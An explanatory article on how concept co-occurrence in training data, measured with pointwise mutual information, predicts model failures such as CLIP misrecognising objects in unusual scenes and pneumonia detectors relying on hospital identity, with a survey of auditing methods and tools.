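# Predicting deployment failures from concept co-occurrence in training data

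## How concepts that appear together in training lead to failures in use

A machine-learning model learns from examples in which some concepts appear together much more often than others. Most photographs of cows, for instance, also show grass. When one of these concepts later appears without the other, the model may make mistakes that tests on data similar to the training data would not reveal. Researchers have begun to predict such mistakes from the training data before anyone uses the model.

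In this research, a *concept* is any property or thing that a person or program can mark as present or absent in a training example, such as an object in a photograph ("broom"), a language ("Spanish"), a colour, or the hospital that produced an X-ray. Two concepts *co-occur* when both are present in the same example, which may be a picture with its caption or a whole web document, depending on the data. Very common concepts often appear together by chance, so researchers usually care less about the raw count than about *coupling*, which is how much more often two concepts appear together than they would by chance, given their separate frequencies. They usually measure coupling with pointwise mutual information (PMI).

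Companies that provide models typically discover the full range of failures only after deployment, once many different users have tried many different things (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026). A forecast has to come earlier and be specific enough to turn out wrong. It should state a combination of concepts and an expected error that a later test can check, such as "this classifier will mistake English code for prose". Failures are easier to fix when they are predicted early, because a developer who has not yet trained the model can still add the missing examples. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) try to estimate how often a language model will get certain facts wrong before its training begins.

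### The four-cell grid

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that separates computer code from ordinary prose. The developer collects a thousand passages of each, labels the code A and the prose B, and does not notice that all the code has Spanish comments and variable names while all the prose is in English. Two yes/no concepts give four combinations, and the training data contains only two of them:

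| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 1,000 passages, label A | none |
| **Prose** | none | 1,000 passages, label B |

The developer meant "A is for code", but "A is for Spanish" fits every training passage just as well. Four rules fit the training data, because the labels don't determine the answer for the two empty cells, Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that goes by language would label Spanish prose A and English code B, and one that goes by code would do the reverse. A classifier could also label both A or both B.

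Another million passages of Spanish code and English prose would not eliminate any of the four rules. The standard check of testing the finished model on held-back data would not either, because that data has the same two empty cells and all four rules get a perfect score on it. Only a passage from an empty cell can distinguish the intended rule from the others, and only if someone who knows the intended rule has labelled it.

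D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-back data. They retrained production-grade systems for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets a model's starting point. The retrained models performed equally well on the ordinary test but differently on tests designed to probe one particular behaviour.

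The outcome can still be predictable when the training data leaves the rule open. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a model's parameters that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one results depends on chance and on the model's inductive biases, which are the tendencies towards some solutions over others that come from its design and training method. Unlike chance, a stable bias is not hard to forecast. For text classifiers, a single number per concept, its *feature strength*, is a good predictor of which of two coupled concepts the model will follow.

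The link between Spanish and label A is a *spurious correlation*, a link between a concept and the right answer that holds in the training data but need not hold in use. In their survey *The Clever Hans Mirage*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) trace many spurious correlations to the way people select data, and others to sampling noise. The title refers to a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. For this classifier, English code is an *out-of-distribution (OOD) input*, an input of a kind that the training data contained rarely or never. Most of the world's code would qualify. If the classifier goes by language and labels English code B, that is *misgeneralisation*, meaning that behaviour that was right in training extends to new inputs in a way the developers did not intend.

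### Three routes to an error

Lopsided co-occurrence can do harm in at least three ways, and it matters which, because each supports a different forecast.

A model may recognise an object less accurately when it appears in an unusual combination. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) found that CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, identifies the same object, such as a broom, less accurately when the other thing in the picture rarely shared a caption with it in training. Every word on their list appeared more than 10,000 times, so the objects themselves were common. The weakness was in *compositional generalisation*, the ability to handle a new combination of concepts that each occurred in training. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests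 this ability strictly, using photographs of objects that each appeared in training but never together. Collecting every combination in advance is unrealistic, because Qu and Xie's list of 21,718 words already yields about 236 million pairs, and real scenes contain more than two things.

Language models can give a wrong answer because it appears with the subject of the question more often than the right answer does. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, counted how often pairs of words shared a document in the Pile, the public text collection used to train GPT-J. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J answered Google instead of Nokia, the correct answer. Bell Labs shares 1,744 documents with Nokia and 5,167 with Google. In 38% of its failures, GPT-J ranked a word with a higher co-occurrence count above the right answer, so most of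 its failures need another explanation.

This failure does not require false statements in the training text either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, names Kim Jong Un because "North Korea" overshadows "singer". They reproduced the effect in models they trained from scratch on tightly controlled synthetic statements, none of which was false.

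The remaining route is that of the Spanish code. Two concepts are so tightly coupled that a model can get the right answer from either, and it comes to rely on the one its developers did not intend. Agents that learn by reward can go wrong in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

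A forecaster can expect lower accuracy on a rare pair. When a fact is outnumbered, the forecaster can also predict the error, because the model will probably answer with the more frequent partner. When concepts are tightly coupled, the model may fail across a whole cell of the grid, but the forecaster still has to work out which concept the model will follow.

### Cows on beaches

In the best-known example, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photographs of cows. The tagger labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third photograph, also taken by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow".

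The paper gives only a handful of pictures and does not examine the product's training data, so it shows that the error happens but not how often or why. The tagger may recognise cows less well in odd surroundings, or it may have been treating pasture as the sign of a cow all along. Testing it on a photograph of an empty pasture would help to tell these explanations apart, because the label "cow" there would point to the second.

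The same paper reports an experiment with camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A camera trap never moves, so the species recorded at each site always appear with that site's background. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on 13,553 images taken on even-numbered days at ten sites in the American Southwest. They tested it on images taken at the same sites on odd-numbered days, and on images from nine other sites in the region. The animals belonged to the same 15 classes throughout. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones.

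Part of that gap seems to come from the background. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, which halved the gap in percentage points. But the rate at new sites was still more than double, so differences that survive cropping, such as lighting and camera angle, probably matter too. A change in the mix of species is a less likely cause, since the mix was similar in both groups of sites. *WildIng* (2026) uses the same dataset, together with images from the Serengeti, to test how well wildlife-recognition models carry over from one continent to another.

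### Pneumonia detectors and the hospital

The medical case is better evidence, because the counts are available and the researchers changed them on purpose. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested the networks on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The grid for the two training sources looks like this:

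| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mount Sinai** | 14,515 | 27,881 | 34.2% |
| **NIH** | 1,353 | 110,767 | 1.2% |

The training data includes patients with and without pneumonia from both hospitals, but pneumonia is about 28 times as common at Mount Sinai as at NIH. The study measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it; random guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861. The network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It reached only 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart.

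Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, which makes that comparison shaky. So Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on patients from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Strengthening the link between hospital and pneumonia in the training data therefore made the model look better on the usual test while making it worse at the outside hospital.

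Retellings of this study, including the one by Jiang and colleagues, tend to blame a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the X-ray. The images that highlight the token come from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital, not the disease. Cropping out the token would probably have changed little, because that network could identify the hospital from many other parts of the image. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

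The case also differs from the Spanish code, in a way that matters for forecasting, because knowing the hospital improves predictions on the pooled data. A model that ignored the hospital would score worse on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and would expect identically trained models to share the defect. In the code example, the intended rule scores as well as any other, and two training runs may end up with different rules.

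Anyone with the labels could have drawn up the pneumonia table before training a network. Medical guidance has since moved toward recommending such checks. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) advises developers to check how labels correlate with incidental facts, such as which instruments are in view, and to collect data so that those facts vary within every class.

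### From a count to a forecast

Counts of a model's training data reveal some later failures more clearly than others. In the pneumonia study, a simple table clearly shows the problem, but counts are less informative in other results.

Some co-occurrences that look risky in the training data do not affect a model's predictions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined a standard collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide, among other things, whether one sentence contradicts the other. The odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on the data may or may not use that cue. To find out, the study edited suspicious cues out of the sentences, kept the meaning, and checked whether the predictions changed. Of ten cues flagged in the data, the language model BERT depended on nine and the closely related RoBERTa on six.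 RoBERTa did not rely on cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both had trained on the same sentences, so no count of those sentences could have predicted the difference.

Other failures leave no obvious trace in the training text. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) compares ways of predicting, from the data alone, what unintended behaviour a language model will pick up in further training. Searching the data by keyword and by meaning gave a predicted risk of 0% in every test, including one where the behaviour's actual rate after training was 63%. A co-occurrence count is less crude than a keyword search, but it too can only detect concepts that someone has thought to look for.

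## Counting concepts and measuring how tightly they are coupled

Auditing training data for coupled concepts involves choosing a list of concepts, marking which of them each training example contains, deciding what counts as one example, counting concepts and pairs, and scoring how far each pair's co-occurrence departs from chance. The counting and scoring are fairly easy. Most errors arise earlier, when a concept is missing from the list or goes unmarked in examples that contain it.

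### Choosing the concepts

The list of concepts can come from the training data. Qu and Xie started with the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They dropped words such as "the" and "of", reduced the rest to dictionary form so that "brooms" counted as "broom", and kept every word that appeared more than 10,000 times. For their test images, they kept only the nouns and adjectives from this list and used a language model to screen out words that are hard to picture, such as "success".

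An auditor can also choose which concepts to count based on the model's expected use. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* uses 945 nouns from the captions of the two photograph collections it tests its models on. This keeps the list short and relevant, but the list contains only tangible objects, so it would miss failures that depend on an action or a visual style.

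Neither approach would necessarily have helped the developer whose code was all in Spanish, since someone who hasn't noticed the Spanish is unlikely to list it. So it seems wise to list facts about how the data was produced, such as its source, date, language and file format, as well as what the examples depict. In the pneumonia study, for example, the harmful concept was the hospital, which was already in the records.

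### Marking concepts in each example

Searching captions for words is the easiest way to mark concepts, but it depends on what people write. Someone who photographs a broom in a kitchen may write only "my new broom", because the kitchen is obvious. People probably leave out the usual setting more often than a surprising one, which makes an object and its usual setting look less coupled than they are. Random omissions would do little harm. If captions left out half of all brooms regardless of the surroundings, the count of brooms and the count of brooms in kitchens would both halve, and the measured coupling would stay the same. Qu and Xie acknowledge that they did not check their caption words against human labels of the images.

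Instead of relying on captions alone, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* also uses the image tagger RAM++, and counts an object as present only if the tagger finds it and the caption names it. This removes errors such as a laptop counted as an "apple", but it also removes every background object that the caption omits. The training data appeared to lack the combination of objects in 17–44% of test items when the task was to find the picture for a caption, and in 89–98% when the task was to find the caption for a picture. The paper attributes the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently. Many of the combinations that appeared to be missing were probably in the training pictures.

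CLIP can also do the marking. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses it to compare each image with the name of a concept, such as "snow", and determine whether the concept is present. This works for any concept with a name, but CLIP recognises objects less well when they appear in unusual combinations. It may therefore miss the pairs the audit is meant to find and make them seem even rarer. A person should check a sample of the images before anyone trusts a nearly empty cell.

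Entity-linking software connects each mention of a person, place or company to a single entry in a reference database, so that "NYC" and "New York City" count together and Paris, Texas, does not count as the French capital. This works well for factual questions, such as who owns Bell Labs. The software does not label tone, format or language, and it can miss mentions of a company that the text calls only "the firm".

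A language model can mark almost anything that someone can describe, including tone. But Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that running one over a large corpus is expensive and that its labels can change with the wording of the prompt. They propose a different kind of marker, which also helps with unlisted concepts.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger model as a combination of a few active "features" out of many thousands. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs or slang. Jiang, Sun and colleagues run each text through the language model Llama 3.3 70B and mark a feature as present if it becomes active anywhere in the text. Their autoencoder has 61,521 features with a written description, so one pass checks for tens of thousands of concepts without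 anyone having to list them beforehand.

To test whether this finds real couplings, they hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with lots of emojis or baseball rules in slang, among 990 ordinary ones. The features recovered the planted pairs. They also gave a language model batches of 1,000 texts and asked it for up to ten correlations per batch. When 1% of the texts had the planted combination, the model found the link between Croatian and emojis in one batch out of ten, and the link between baseball rules and slang in all ten. At 0.2%, it found the baseball link in none. This is evidence against asking a language model an open question about a whole dataset, but weaker evidence against using one to mark a concept that the auditor has already chosen.

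The method also found a link between concepts in real training data. In 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open language model, features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts often appeared alongside features for "hope" in the answers. The cause was a stock phrase, "I hope it is correct", which the model that wrote the examples had been told to include. Tulu 3 picked up the phrase and used it even in answers to some coding questions, especially ones with several parts and a named character. The audit therefore gave the researchers a testable prediction about new inputs, which partly held.

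For images, *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder features with captions written by two image–text models. Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of true cases found. A perfect score is 1. Across six labelled datasets, the features averaged 0.72 and the two models' captions 0.58 and 0.43. The captions tended to be too general, for example "pattern" for a dotted pattern. The comparison somewhat favours the features, because the researchers used labelled examples to pick the best feature and threshold for each concept and did no such tuning for the captions. Even so, the features scored only 0.57 on textures and 0.55 on emotions.

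Features cover only what the autoencoder learned from its own training data, and their written descriptions can be wrong. The company that made the autoencoder for Llama removed many features for harmful content, which would be a serious gap in a safety audit. A general feature can also fail to activate when a more specific one does, a problem called feature absorption. This would make a combination look missing from the four-cell grid even though it is in the data.

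### Choosing the counting unit

For a model like CLIP, the natural unit for counting is one picture with its caption, because the model learns from the two together. For a language model, there are more units to choose from. Kang and Choi used whole documents in the Bell Labs study, but two words at opposite ends of a long report may be unrelated.

Document length can also make unrelated words look coupled. Suppose half the documents are long and half are short, and two words each appear in 10% of the long documents and 1% of the short ones, independently within each group. In the pooled data, the words appear in the same document 1.67 times as often as chance would predict, because both are more common in long documents. Counting within windows of a fixed length, such as 100 words, reduces this problem but misses links between more distant passages.

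Mixed sources have a similar effect. In the Pile, which the Bell Labs study also used, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found that a question-and-answer format went together with software. This was because much of the data comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Such a coupling is real, and a model may learn it, but the auditor should know that it comes from one source. In fine-tuning data, marking the prompt and the answer separately also helps, because a coupling can link something in the prompt to something in the answer, as the Tulu phrase did.

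### From raw counts to PMI

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 captions, of which 2,000 mention a broom, 20,000 a kitchen and 30,000 a beach. If brooms and kitchens were unrelated, 2% of the broom captions, or 40, would mention a kitchen, because 2% of all captions do. The actual number is 400. By the same reasoning, 60 captions should mention both a broom and a beach, but only 3 do.

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed and the expected number:

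PMI(x, y) = ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ] = ln (observed / expected)

Here p(x) is the share of examples that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The PMI is ln(400/40) = 2.30 for broom and kitchen, and ln(3/60) = −3.00 for broom and beach. A PMI of zero means the two concepts appear together exactly as often as they would by chance.

Ranking concept pairs by raw counts would be misleading. If kitchen and beach appeared together in 450 captions, they would rank above broom and kitchen, even though they would appear together less often than the 600 times expected by chance (PMI −0.29).

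Qu and Xie note that the formula extends to any number of concepts by dividing the share of examples that contain all of them by the product of their separate shares. However, one coupled pair is enough to raise the result. If "red" is unrelated to both brooms and kitchens, the three together still score 2.30, the same as brooms and kitchens alone. The expected counts also shrink quickly as concepts are added. Only 1.2 captions with a broom, a kitchen and a beach would be expected by chance, and finding none would mean little, since that would happen 30% of the time.

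PMI values from different papers are not always comparable. Some papers take logarithms to base 2, and the formulas that Qu and Xie print divide by the number of distinct words and word pairs instead of the number of captions. Applied as printed to 400 million captions, those formulas lower every score by about 19 in natural logs. This shift changes no ranking or correlation, but a score of zero no longer means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts.

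### Small counts and pairs never seen

A count of 3 gives only a rough estimate of how rare a pair is. If captions with both a broom and a beach turn up independently at a steady rate, a count of 3 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of 0.6 to 8.8 per million captions, which puts the PMI between −4.6 and −1.9. The pair is clearly rarer than chance predicts, because the 60 expected by chance is far above that range, but it could be anywhere from 7 to nearly 100 times rarer. For broom and kitchen, the same calculation gives a much narrower PMI range of 2.20 to 2.40.

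Even this is optimistic, because the three captions might come from copies of one popular photograph, which would make them a single observation. Tagging errors also matter more when counts are small. A tagger that wrongly labels one picture in a thousand as a beach would add about two false cases to the three true ones, while two extra kitchens among 400 would make no difference. With so few examples, reading them is usually quicker and more reliable than any statistical correction.

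For a pair that never occurs, the formula takes the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The usual remedy is *smoothing*, which means adding a small number to every count. Qu and Xie add 1 to each pair count and 10,000 to each single-word count. Adding 10,000 doubles the count of a word that only just made their list, which lowers its scores by about 0.69 compared with those of very common words.

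Adding 1 to the pair count alone can also make a pair that never occurs in the data look coupled. Two words that each appear in 700 of the million captions would be expected to appear together about 0.5 times by chance. If they never do, adding 1 gives a PMI of about +0.7. A simple fix is to add 1 to the expected count as well. The score then becomes −0.4, close to zero, which is reasonable with so little evidence. For broom and beach it becomes −2.72, which still indicates that the pair occurs less often than chance would predict.

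### Where PMI misleads, and the alternatives

PMI has weaknesses with both very rare and very common concepts. If two words each appear in only one caption, and it's the same caption, their PMI is 13.8, far above that of broom and kitchen. This is one reason to set a minimum frequency, as Qu and Xie did. Very common concepts can't reach a high PMI even when they always appear together, because they would often appear together by chance.

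The two most clearly harmful datasets in the previous section show how much this matters. The table lists their scores alongside those for the broom. *Conditional probability* is the share of examples containing one concept that also contain the other, and the table uses the larger of the values for the two directions. *Normalised PMI* (NPMI) divides PMI by −ln p(x, y) to give a scale from −1 (never together) through 0 (independent) to 1 (always together).

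| Pair | Observed | Expected | PMI | Conditional probability | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broom and kitchen** | 400 | 40 | 2.30 | 20% | 0.29 |
| **Broom and beach** | 3 | 60 | −3.00 | 0.15% | −0.24 |
| **Mount Sinai and pneumonia** | 14,515 | 4,354 | 1.20 | 91% | 0.51 |
| **Spanish and code** | 1,000 | 500 | 0.69 | 100% | 1.00 |

Spanish and code never appear without each other in the training data, yet they have the lowest PMI of the three positive pairs. They rank first by both NPMI and conditional probability. An auditor who ranked pairs by PMI alone could easily miss that two cells, Spanish without code and code without Spanish, are empty.

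Conditional probability is easy to explain and has a direction. Of the patients with pneumonia, 91% came from Mount Sinai, but only 34% of Mount Sinai's patients had pneumonia. But it does not correct for how common a concept is. If 95% of all captions were in English, about 95% of broom captions would be too, even if brooms had no particular link to English. Jiang, Sun and colleagues tried both measures and preferred NPMI, partly because so many pairs had a high conditional probability that it was hard to choose a cut-off. NPMI does not solve the problem of rare words, though, because two words that each appear only once, in the same caption, get the maximum score of 1.

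The two kinds of failure need different measures. PMI is a sensible first choice for recognition errors on unusual pairs, because it measures how scarce a pair is given how frequent its parts are. For concepts that a model might confuse with each other, the auditor should check the four cells directly to see which are empty or nearly empty.

### Hundreds of millions of pairs

Qu and Xie's list of 21,718 words yields 236 million pairs, and storing a count for each takes less than a gigabyte. The computation needed to count them depends more on the length of the examples. A caption with ten listed words contains 45 pairs, while a document with a thousand contains nearly half a million. Storing counts for triples would take far more space, since the same list produces about 1.7 trillion of them.

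The results are harder to interpret than to compute. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking coupled by accident, 236 million pairs would yield about 236,000 false positives. Many of the real couplings are trivial, such as "dog" and "pet". To filter these out, Jiang, Sun and colleagues keep pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions differ in meaning. They also discard pairs of features that respond to the same word or to neighbouring words, since such features often represent the same concept. A person still has to read the texts in which the remaining pairs occur together.

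A developer working on a particular classifier can narrow the search much further by pairing each concept only with the classifier's labels. With 1,000 labels and 21,718 concepts, that leaves about 22 million pairs. However, the audit will miss pairs of concepts that are coupled with each other but not with any label.

### Tools for searching and auditing

For an auditor who already suspects a pair of phrases, the quickest tool is infini-gram, a search engine for very large text collections (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024, *Infini-gram*). It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in this list, so the engine can count them by finding only the first and the last. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Building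 the index took about two days on one large machine.

Counts of two phrases together are less dependable. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the public service counts a pair only if the phrases are within 100 tokens of each other, a limit that users can raise to 1,000. If either phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines a random sample and estimates the total. According to the documentation, this can produce a count of zero even for simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil". If a phrase occurs 50 million times, 500 of them near the other phrase, a sample of 50,000 would contain an average of 0.5 of those 500 cases, and usually none.

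A false zero is a serious error in a search for missing combinations. The service marks such counts as approximate, so users can spot them, and infini-gram's *Python Package* has no fixed limits when run locally. The service also counts occurrences of a phrase rather than documents that contain it. Calculating PMI requires the single counts, the pair counts and the total to use the same unit.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) describes a broader set of tools that scan a whole corpus. They count duplicates, languages and personal information, and measure how often mentions of demographic groups appear with positive or negative sentiment. The duplicate count is useful here because copies inflate the counts of rare concept pairs. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) lists tools for browsing image and speech datasets, as well as clip-retrieval, which finds the images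 and captions nearest to a query.

More recent tools can search newer text, so an auditor can check whether a coupling has changed over time. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* has an index of web pages from a 2025 crawl, and Infini-News' *API v2* searches news by year of collection, up to 2026. *SoftMatcha* (2025) allows approximate matches in billion-word corpora, which should help when people express one concept in several ways.

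*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from a model's answer back to the data. In about 4.5 seconds, it matches passages of the answer word for word against all 4.6 trillion tokens on which the model trained. This can help explain an error afterwards but doesn't forecast one, and the tool's makers caution that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. Small changes in wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did poorly on code passages longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables.

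Among tools for images, the older REVISE relies on labels that a dataset already has, such as objects, people and places. Choi and Lim's ConceptScope needs only the class labels and finds the other concepts itself. It hides each concept's part of the picture and measures how much CLIP's confidence in "sea turtle" drops, which helps separate a turtle's shell from the beach it lies on. It then flags concepts that have little effect on CLIP's confidence but are unusually strong in the class. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Because ConceptScope compares concepts only within a class, it could also flag something common to every class, a weakness it shares with conditional probability.

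### When the training data is secret

All of these methods need the training data, which many developers do not publish. An outsider can instead count concepts in a similar public dataset, and there is evidence from image–text models that this substitution can work. Other methods look for coupled concepts in a trained model's weights and need no data.

A public web crawl is a poor substitute for fine-tuning data, which is smaller and put together more deliberately. The phrase in Tulu 3 came from one instruction to the model that wrote the examples, so counting web pages would not have revealed it. But a company that adapts a model for its own use often owns the fine-tuning data and can audit all of it, even without knowing anything about the original training. The original developer could also run the counts privately and release only the totals, so that outsiders could fill in a four-cell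 grid without seeing the documents.

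## Forecasting recognition errors in image–text models

Image–text models are well suited to testing forecasts from co-occurrence counts because several of them were trained on public captions and wrong labels are easy to score. Most of the evidence concerns CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and other groups have since retrained on public data. The findings seem to conflict. Qu and Xie found that CLIP recognises an object less accurately when it is beside something it rarely appears with, but Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues found in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* that CLIP performs almost as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones.

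### How CLIP matches images with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. In training, CLIP receives a batch of N images with their N captions and computes a similarity score s for every image with every caption. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(caption j | image i) = exp(s_ij / T) / [exp(s_i1 / T) + … + exp(s_iN / T)]

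The temperature T controls how strongly probability is concentrated on the highest score. Training adjusts both networks to raise the probability of each image's own caption. It also raises the probability of each caption's own image, using the same formula with images and captions swapped.

To classify a photograph, a user writes a short caption for each label, such as "a photo of a broom", and picks the label whose caption the model scores as the best match. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples of those classes.

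Contrastive training doesn't require CLIP to represent a broom separately from the kitchen around it. CLIP may be able to pick out "a broom in a kitchen" from the other captions in a batch by recognising only the kitchen. The embedding also covers the whole image, so everything else in the picture affects how well the embedding matches "a photo of a broom".

### What counts of single concepts predict

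Earlier work counted concepts one at a time. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP's performance on a concept rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in the training data. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 images of a concept adds five percentage points, going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about another five but takes ten times as many new images. The trend held across five CLIP designs and four training sets, for both classification and retrieval.

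A rare pair of concepts often contains a rare concept, which makes errors on rare pairs hard to interpret. A model might fail on a photograph of a theremin in a canoe because it has seen few theremins, rather than because it has rarely seen the two together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) helps separate these effects because it corrects for how common each concept is.

### Objects in unusual company

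Qu and Xie built a test set called GenPairs from 200,000 pairs of words. Each pair combines the name of an ImageNet class, such as "banana", with a companion word, such as "breakfast". The pairs cover a wide range of PMI in the LAION-400M captions, including some whose words never appear together in a caption. For each pair, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote a caption featuring both words, and the image generator Flux.1-dev produced an image from it. Qu and Xie then tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class in each image.

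CLIP's accuracy was 14 points lower on the 5% of images with the lowest pointwise mutual information (PMI) than on the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. When Qu and Xie averaged PMI over all the pairs of words in the caption, the gap grew to 18 points and the correlation rose to 0.99, so the rest of the scene seems to affect accuracy too.

In one example, CLIP correctly labelled a music speaker with a cable wrapped around its base, but mislabelled one with butter melting over it as a joystick. After a correction for the offset in Qu and Xie's printed formula, "speaker" and "cable" appear together in captions about as often as chance predicts, while "speaker" and "butter" appear together about a hundredth as often as chance predicts.

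The gap could arise because an object is harder to recognise beside something it rarely appears with, or because the model infers the object from what usually appears with it, as it might infer a banana from a breakfast table. Images of each object alone would help distinguish these explanations, but GenPairs has none. The distinction matters for forecasting because, if the model relies on such inference, its accuracy on ordinary photographs overstates how well it recognises the objects themselves.

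Flux may also generate unusual scenes less faithfully, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to CLIP. A second test set, ImageNet-Paste, avoids much of this problem. Qu and Xie took real ImageNet photographs and pasted a cut-out of a companion object onto each at a random position. The cut-out was at most a tenth of the photograph's size. They gave every class companions with a range of PMI values, so easy classes could not cluster at one end of the PMI scale.

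The gap on these photographs was 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75. These numbers are smaller, but the result is more convincing. The main object is real and every image has something pasted onto it, so neither a badly drawn main object nor the general oddness of a cut-out explains why low-PMI pasted objects hurt recognition more.

Larger models narrowed the gap on GenPairs only slightly. Among four CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, it fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

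Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet photographs with companion objects pasted into them. This reduced the gap to 1 point on new pasted images, but on GenPairs it made hardly any difference compared with fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore small cut-outs, which would not help with a scene where both objects are large.

Qu and Xie retitled the study *Worse Together* for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and in that version called this kind of fine-tuning "a promising strategy". A developer who tries it should test the fine-tuned model on images made differently from the training images.

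### Questions about images

Many systems that answer questions about images get their visual input from CLIP. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model far weaker than current systems, passes CLIP's output through a small connecting network to a language model. Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA on top of a CLIP model whose training captions they had counted. They tested it on VQAv2, a set of questions about objects, numbers and positions in photographs, and TextVQA, where the model also has to read text in the picture.

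They scored each example by the average PMI of all the word pairs in the question and its correct answer. For example, the question "Who is wearing glasses?" and the answer "woman" give three pairs from the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman". They then repeated the main tests with the standard LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP. The table gives the gap between the top and bottom 5% of examples by PMI, and the correlation r.

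| Questions | LLaVA with LAION-400M CLIP | LLaVA with OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| **TextVQA** | 15 points, r = 0.70 | 10 points, r = 0.76 |
| **VQAv2, open-ended** | 15 points, r = 0.62 | 13 points, r = 0.73 |
| **VQAv2, yes/no** | 4 points, r = 0.80 | not reported |

A larger CLIP again made only a modest difference. Between the smallest and largest models, the gap fell from 15.8 to 14.0 points on open-ended VQAv2 questions and from 16.1 to 15.3 on TextVQA, with no steady trend across the sizes in between.

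These results are harder to interpret than those for CLIP alone. Because the score includes the correct answer, it partly measures how easy the answer is to guess. "Banana" and "yellow" often appear together, so a language model could answer a question about a banana's colour without the image. Running the same questions with blank images would show how much of the gap comes from guessing.

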